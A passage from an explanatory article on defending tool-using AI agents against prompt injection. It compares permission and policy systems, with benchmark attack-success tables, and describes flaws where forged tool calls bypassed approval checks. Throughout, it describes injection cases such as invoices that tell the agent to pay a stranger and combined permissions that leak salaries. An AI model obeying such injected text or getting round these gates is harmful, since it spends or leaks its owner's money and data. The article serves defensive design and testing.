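| Another email says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Also send email, if the policy-writing model is fooled | Expansion, which needs approval |

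If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* narrows *P* when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether this holds. A fooled model can therefore propose a policy that allows more calls, but it can't put that policy into effect.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers set it to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The rate was 2.5% without any updates and zero with careful human review. Only 6% of updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues say Progent maintained the agent's ability to complete tasks.

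*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes its permissions from existing OAuth scopes. It works out which scopes include others, calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve any new ones. As on a phone, the user can allow a permission once, for the session or always. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

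An algorithm calculated the permissions better than language models did. The models' choices allowed up to 2.19 times as many API methods, on average, as MiniScope's. The MiniScope paper also reports that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested scopes covering 50 methods when scopes covering 32 would have been enough.

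MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure attack success or completed tasks, and they exclude attacks that stay within a permission the user has granted. If the owner once chose "always allow" for payments, MiniScope won't stop the stranger's payment.

**AgentCap.** Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine permissions with a record of where arguments came from. For each approved call, AgentCap issues a short-lived signed token, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. Shortened and rearranged, the permission for a payment is:

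```
grant send_money {
  bound_params: [recipient]
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires: [get_balance]
  budget: 1
  ttl: 30s
}
```

The agent must first have permission to check the balance. It can then make one payment within 30 seconds, for one of two stated purposes. The purpose is weak evidence, because the model supplies it. The strongest protection against the stranger is the "bound_params" line, which makes AgentCap refuse a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. AgentCap would accept an account number from the owner's request. The amount isn't bound in this example, so an invoice could still change it.

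AgentCap's tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks:

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
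| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Successful attacks involved arguments the policy hadn't bound, fields it hadn't labelled, or goals that needed only a text reply. Each figure comes from a single run.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o. Without an attack, it completed 68.04% of tasks, against 78.35% for AgentCap. Under attack, it completed 59.64%, well below the unprotected agent's 73.61%. They found that Progent's generated rules often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that Progent hardly reduced task completion. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since the rerun restored two attacks that Progent's developers had excluded. Neither team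 is neutral about its own system, so an engineer choosing between them should measure how many of the company's own tasks each one completes.

### The same invoice under each design

If each system works as its designers intend, the owner's request for a summary leads to these results:

| System | An invoice asks for payment to a stranger | Cedar's invoice asks for payment to Cedar |
|---|---|---|
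| ScopeGate | Refused | **Allowed**, if the amount is within the ceiling |
| CaMeL | Never attempted | Never attempted |
| Progent | Refused, unless someone approves an expansion | Refused, unless someone approves an expansion |
| MiniScope | **Allowed**, if the owner has already granted payments | **Allowed**, if the owner has already granted payments |
| AgentCap | Refused | **Allowed**, if a trusted source also contains Cedar's account |

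CaMeL and Progent handle this case best because both derive what the agent may do from the owner's request. ScopeGate's advantage is that it uses no model and is easy to check. The approaches can be combined. Progent accepts fixed rules that a generated policy can't override, so Alder could permanently forbid payments to unknown accounts and let the generated policy exclude all payments when the owner wants a summary.

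*CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that combining them takes some care. A component that tracks sources may not cover every tool, and a later check may approve an exact payment after another component has discarded the record of where the account number came from.

### Tool calls that no model made

All these designs assume that a tool call reaches the check. In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel that involved a related assumption, that tool calls and approvals are genuine. According to The Hacker News (2026), the software accepted data that only looked like a model's tool call or a person's approval of one. In several cases the model never ran, so its instructions and training could not prevent the call.

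The attacks required different kinds of access, and an attacker could reach only the tools the agent already had. *CVE-2026-18830* (AWS, 2026) says AWS fixed its managed service by rejecting tool calls that a caller supplies. Google now checks an approval against the original tool and arguments, and Vercel requires a one-time authorization linked to a call the model actually made.

ScopeGate would refuse a call that named an unlisted account, no matter who proposed it, as long as the call had to pass through the gate. It would still accept a forged call with permitted values. A secure runtime therefore needs to verify both that a call came from the agent and that it is allowed.

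### Tasks that nobody can foresee

A common objection to these policies is that people use agents because they can't list every step in advance. In the to-do email example, neither the user nor a policy-writing model could know from the request alone that the task would need Slack. The legitimate need and the attacker's demand both arrive in emails, so somebody has to tell them apart.

Asking the user to approve each call brings back the problem of approval pages that people stop reading. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. AgentCap avoids asking the user by having developers write policies beforehand. For its tests, its developers wrote the policies from the benchmark's task descriptions and froze them before testing, so they didn't fit the policies to the results. However, the tests don't show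 how such a policy would handle a task its author had never seen.

The objection is strongest for reading and searching, where an agent's needs are hard to predict and reading one more document usually does little harm. It is weaker for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A company has few tools that do these things and often knows which accounts and recipients are legitimate, so it can apply strict rules to those tools and looser ones to the rest.

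Looser rules for reading also carry a risk, because permitted calls can combine harmfully. An agent that may read staff salaries and email suppliers can be tricked into emailing the salaries to a supplier, even though each call is allowed. ScopeGate's money ceiling has a similar gap. It applies to each call separately, so an attacker could ask for a hundred refunds just below it.

AgentCap lets a policy forbid an agent from holding two particular permissions in the same session. A program checks the policy in advance for dangerous pairs and conflicting rules. One customer-service policy forbade six of the 28 possible pairs, and the check showed that its rules made one tool impossible to use. With CaMeL's more precise reader labels, an agent can email suppliers and read salaries in one session, but the policy blocks any email containing a salary its recipient may not read.

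Neither method covers every case. AgentCap doesn't yet track information an agent remembers between sessions. When several agents share the work, each may have permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous when combined with the others'. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining all the agents' permissions together before deployment to find the combinations that need approval or redesign.

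Some harm requires no tool call. An invoice might cause the agent to report the wrong amount due, and the owner might then pay it personally. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output from Progent's scope, and AgentCap missed some attacks of this kind.

### A negative test

The tester needs a stand-in payment service that records payments without moving money, and a mailbox with two invoices. One is an ordinary invoice from Cedar, an approved supplier, and the other contains an instruction to pay account 999. The tester first asks the agent to pay Cedar's invoice, and the service must record the payment.

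In a new session, the tester asks only for a summary and replaces the model with a script, so that the unauthorized calls are certain to occur. The system must refuse each of these:

- a payment to account 999;
- a payment to Cedar for the exact amount of its invoice;
- a payment to Cedar that a caller submits directly to the agent's runtime, in the form of a finished tool call.

The payment service must have no new entries afterwards. The payment to Cedar reveals the most, because a system that checks only accounts and amounts will allow it.
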